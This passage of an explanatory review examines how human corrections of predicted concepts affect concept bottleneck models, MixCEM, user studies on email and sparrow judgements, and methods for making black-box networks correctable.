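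One proposed minimum standard for any model that people can correct is that, after someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best rule that uses only those concepts. This requires only that using the rest of the image not reduce accuracy, yet most models with a side channel failed to meet the standard on noisy images.

The paper's own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a vector that is the same for all images and adds a part that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent part by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. If the predicted probability is 0.95, that part keeps about 71% of its strength, and at 0.5 it disappears. This works because concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. MixCEM usually met the standard, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a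 set of celebrity faces. On clean bird images with a quarter of the concepts, it scored 74.5% without corrections, compared with 56.5% for a plain bottleneck and 71.4% for a black box.

MixCEM also did better than similar models on TravelingBirds when many concepts were missing. With all the available concepts corrected, it scored more than ten points higher than a concept embedding model trained to respond to corrections.

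These experiments again use an oracle, which identifies concepts as accurately in a speckled photograph as in a clean one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that when a shift makes a concept unreadable to the expert too, the expert cannot correct it, and the poisoning may remain. Corrections on shifted inputs therefore help most when the shift confuses networks but not people.

### What people did

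Bogani and colleagues tested bottleneck models in two online studies. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the other, 342 participants decided which of two similar sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no support, the model's label, the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts that the person could switch on and off to see how the label changed. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had labeled correctly. Participants received no feedback on their answers until the end, if at all, which limited learning during the task.

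| Support | Emails judged correctly (%) | Sparrows judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83 | 83 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the support had no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. On the emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none (p = 0.043 for the label alone, below 0.001 with concepts and 0.002 with adjustable concepts), but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, people with concepts did significantly better than people without support (p = 0.016, and 0.005 with adjustable concepts), while people with only the label did not (p = 0.512). But people with adjustable concepts did not do significantly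 better than people with only the label (p = 0.637), which is the comparison that bears on whether concepts help.

Of the people who could change concepts, 36% in the email study and 35% in the sparrow study never did. The others mostly used the feature as intended. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly, whereas the oracle corrects every mistake. In the email study, where concepts such as "operational tone" are a matter of judgement, the figures were 22% and 9%, and changing concepts did not make people more accurate.

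When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, accuracy on the sparrows in the group with adjustable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). This is their strongest evidence for correction, but they acknowledge that people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable, because the researchers removed passive participants from one group and could not identify similar people in the other. From the published averages, the 30 people who never interacted scored about 77%, so excluding them would raise the group's average even if interacting had no effect.

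Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because excluding passive participants did not raise accuracy in the email study. This is reasonable, but motivation may matter more for examining an unfamiliar bird than for reading an email. A study could test for self-selection by requiring one group to check the concepts.

The model alone was right 80% of the time, so people with adjustable concepts beat it by only about three points. They also followed some of its mistakes. On the sparrows that the model got wrong, people with adjustable concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging from the averages, people without support were right on roughly 70% of the same images, though the researchers found no significant difference.

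The email model was right on 92.3% of its test data, but the researchers chose the study's emails so that it would be right on only 80% of them. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the label (68% against 55%, p = 0.047). Such emails would be rarer in use. If the model were right 92.3% of the time, and participants' accuracy stayed the same on the emails it got right and on those it got wrong, both groups would score about 85%, less than the model alone.

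Interaction also reduced trust. In both studies, when asked whether the model could outperform a novice, people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings than people who saw only its label. This may be helpful if it makes people more alert to mistakes, but harmful if they start to ignore good advice.

Bogani and colleagues also review two earlier studies by Furby and colleagues (2025). In the first, members of the public played blackjack with a model's help, and interacting with the concepts seemed to improve results when the model was less accurate. However, each condition had only 13 people, who had to set yes-or-no concepts with sliders. The second is the only study in the review that had experts correct a bottleneck model in their own field. People with expertise in dermatology classified images and could correct the concepts, but they all had the same support, so the study cannot show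 whether correction helped more than the label or the concepts alone. There is therefore still no evidence on whether a bottleneck model corrected by doctors outperforms a black box.

### Giving a black box the same help

Most of these comparisons give expert help to the bottleneck model but not to the black box. In the knee x-ray task, a radiologist who can correct two findings could grade the x-ray instead. Koh and colleagues cite research showing that networks like theirs agree with the consensus grade about as well as an individual radiologist does. If the radiologist's grade and the black box's each had an error of 0.44, and their mistakes were unrelated, the average of the two grades would have an error of 0.44/√2, or 0.31, about the same as the bottleneck's after two corrections. If the same x-rays were hard for both, with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the error would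 be 0.38. Nobody has run this test, so the drop in the bottleneck's error to 0.3 does not yet show that correcting findings is a better use of a radiologist's time than giving a second opinion on the grade. Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit from collaboration would require careful studies with people.

The bird benchmark is a better case for the bottleneck, because many people can see a wing colour without knowing the species and so could not correct a black box's answer directly. Koh and colleagues name this as the kind of setting where corrections should be useful. The robots benchmark has the same structure, and the Sudoku benchmark is a related case in which people need to check only a few conditions instead of the whole board. But a black box can also use help from people who don't know the species, for example by showing them pictures of the few species it ranks highest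 and letting them choose. They could easily do this in the time it takes to make the 13 corrections per photograph that Singhi and colleagues report.

The other possibility is to make the black box itself correctable. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a small set of examples that have concept labels. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a probe to read the concepts from the activations of one of the network's layers.
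2. When a person supplies a concept value, they search for activations that are as close as possible to the original ones but from which the probe reads the new value.
3. They pass the edited activations through the rest of the network to get a new answer.

Editing a layer's activations to correct a concept may not change the network's answer, because a probe can detect a concept that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose the layer has two activations, 0.2 and −0.6, and the probe adds them together, with a sum of 1 meaning that the concept is present. The sum is −0.4, so the probe predicts that the concept is absent. If a person says that it is present, the edit adds 0.7 to each activation, giving 0.9 and 0.1, the closest pair that sums to 1. But if the rest of the network uses only the difference between the activations, the answer stays the same, because that difference is 0.8 before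 and after the edit.

Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the later layers so that the network gives the right label after such edits. On artificial data that followed the structure of a bottleneck, corrections helped the original black box much less than they helped a bottleneck, and fine-tuning made the two about equal. When some concepts were missing, the fine-tuned black box was better than the bottleneck throughout. They also fine-tuned a black box as a multitask model and edited it in the same way. When concepts were missing, it gained less from corrections than the original black box, so training on concept labels was not enough to make a network correctable.

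On chest x-rays from a Boston hospital, corrections did not help the original black box, much as in the example with two activations. They did help the fine-tuned black box, which outperformed the bottleneck. Even without corrections, the fine-tuned black box had the highest AUC, at 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original black box and 0.765 for the bottleneck. The task was to predict whether a patient had any finding, and the concepts were the other findings in the radiologist's report. A patient with any of those findings cannot have a clear x-ray, so correcting all the concepts nearly reveals the answer. The result shows that a black box can learn to use such information, but not how much it would gain on a harder task.

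This comparison may also understate what a bottleneck can do, because Koh and colleagues found that independently trained bottlenecks gain most from corrections. Laguna and colleagues used only jointly trained ones on the x-rays, apart from versions built on top of the trained black box. However, the fine-tuned black box needed far fewer concept labels, because its large training set needed none. In the experiments on artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set was 0.5% of its original size, while a bottleneck trained on the same small set did worse.
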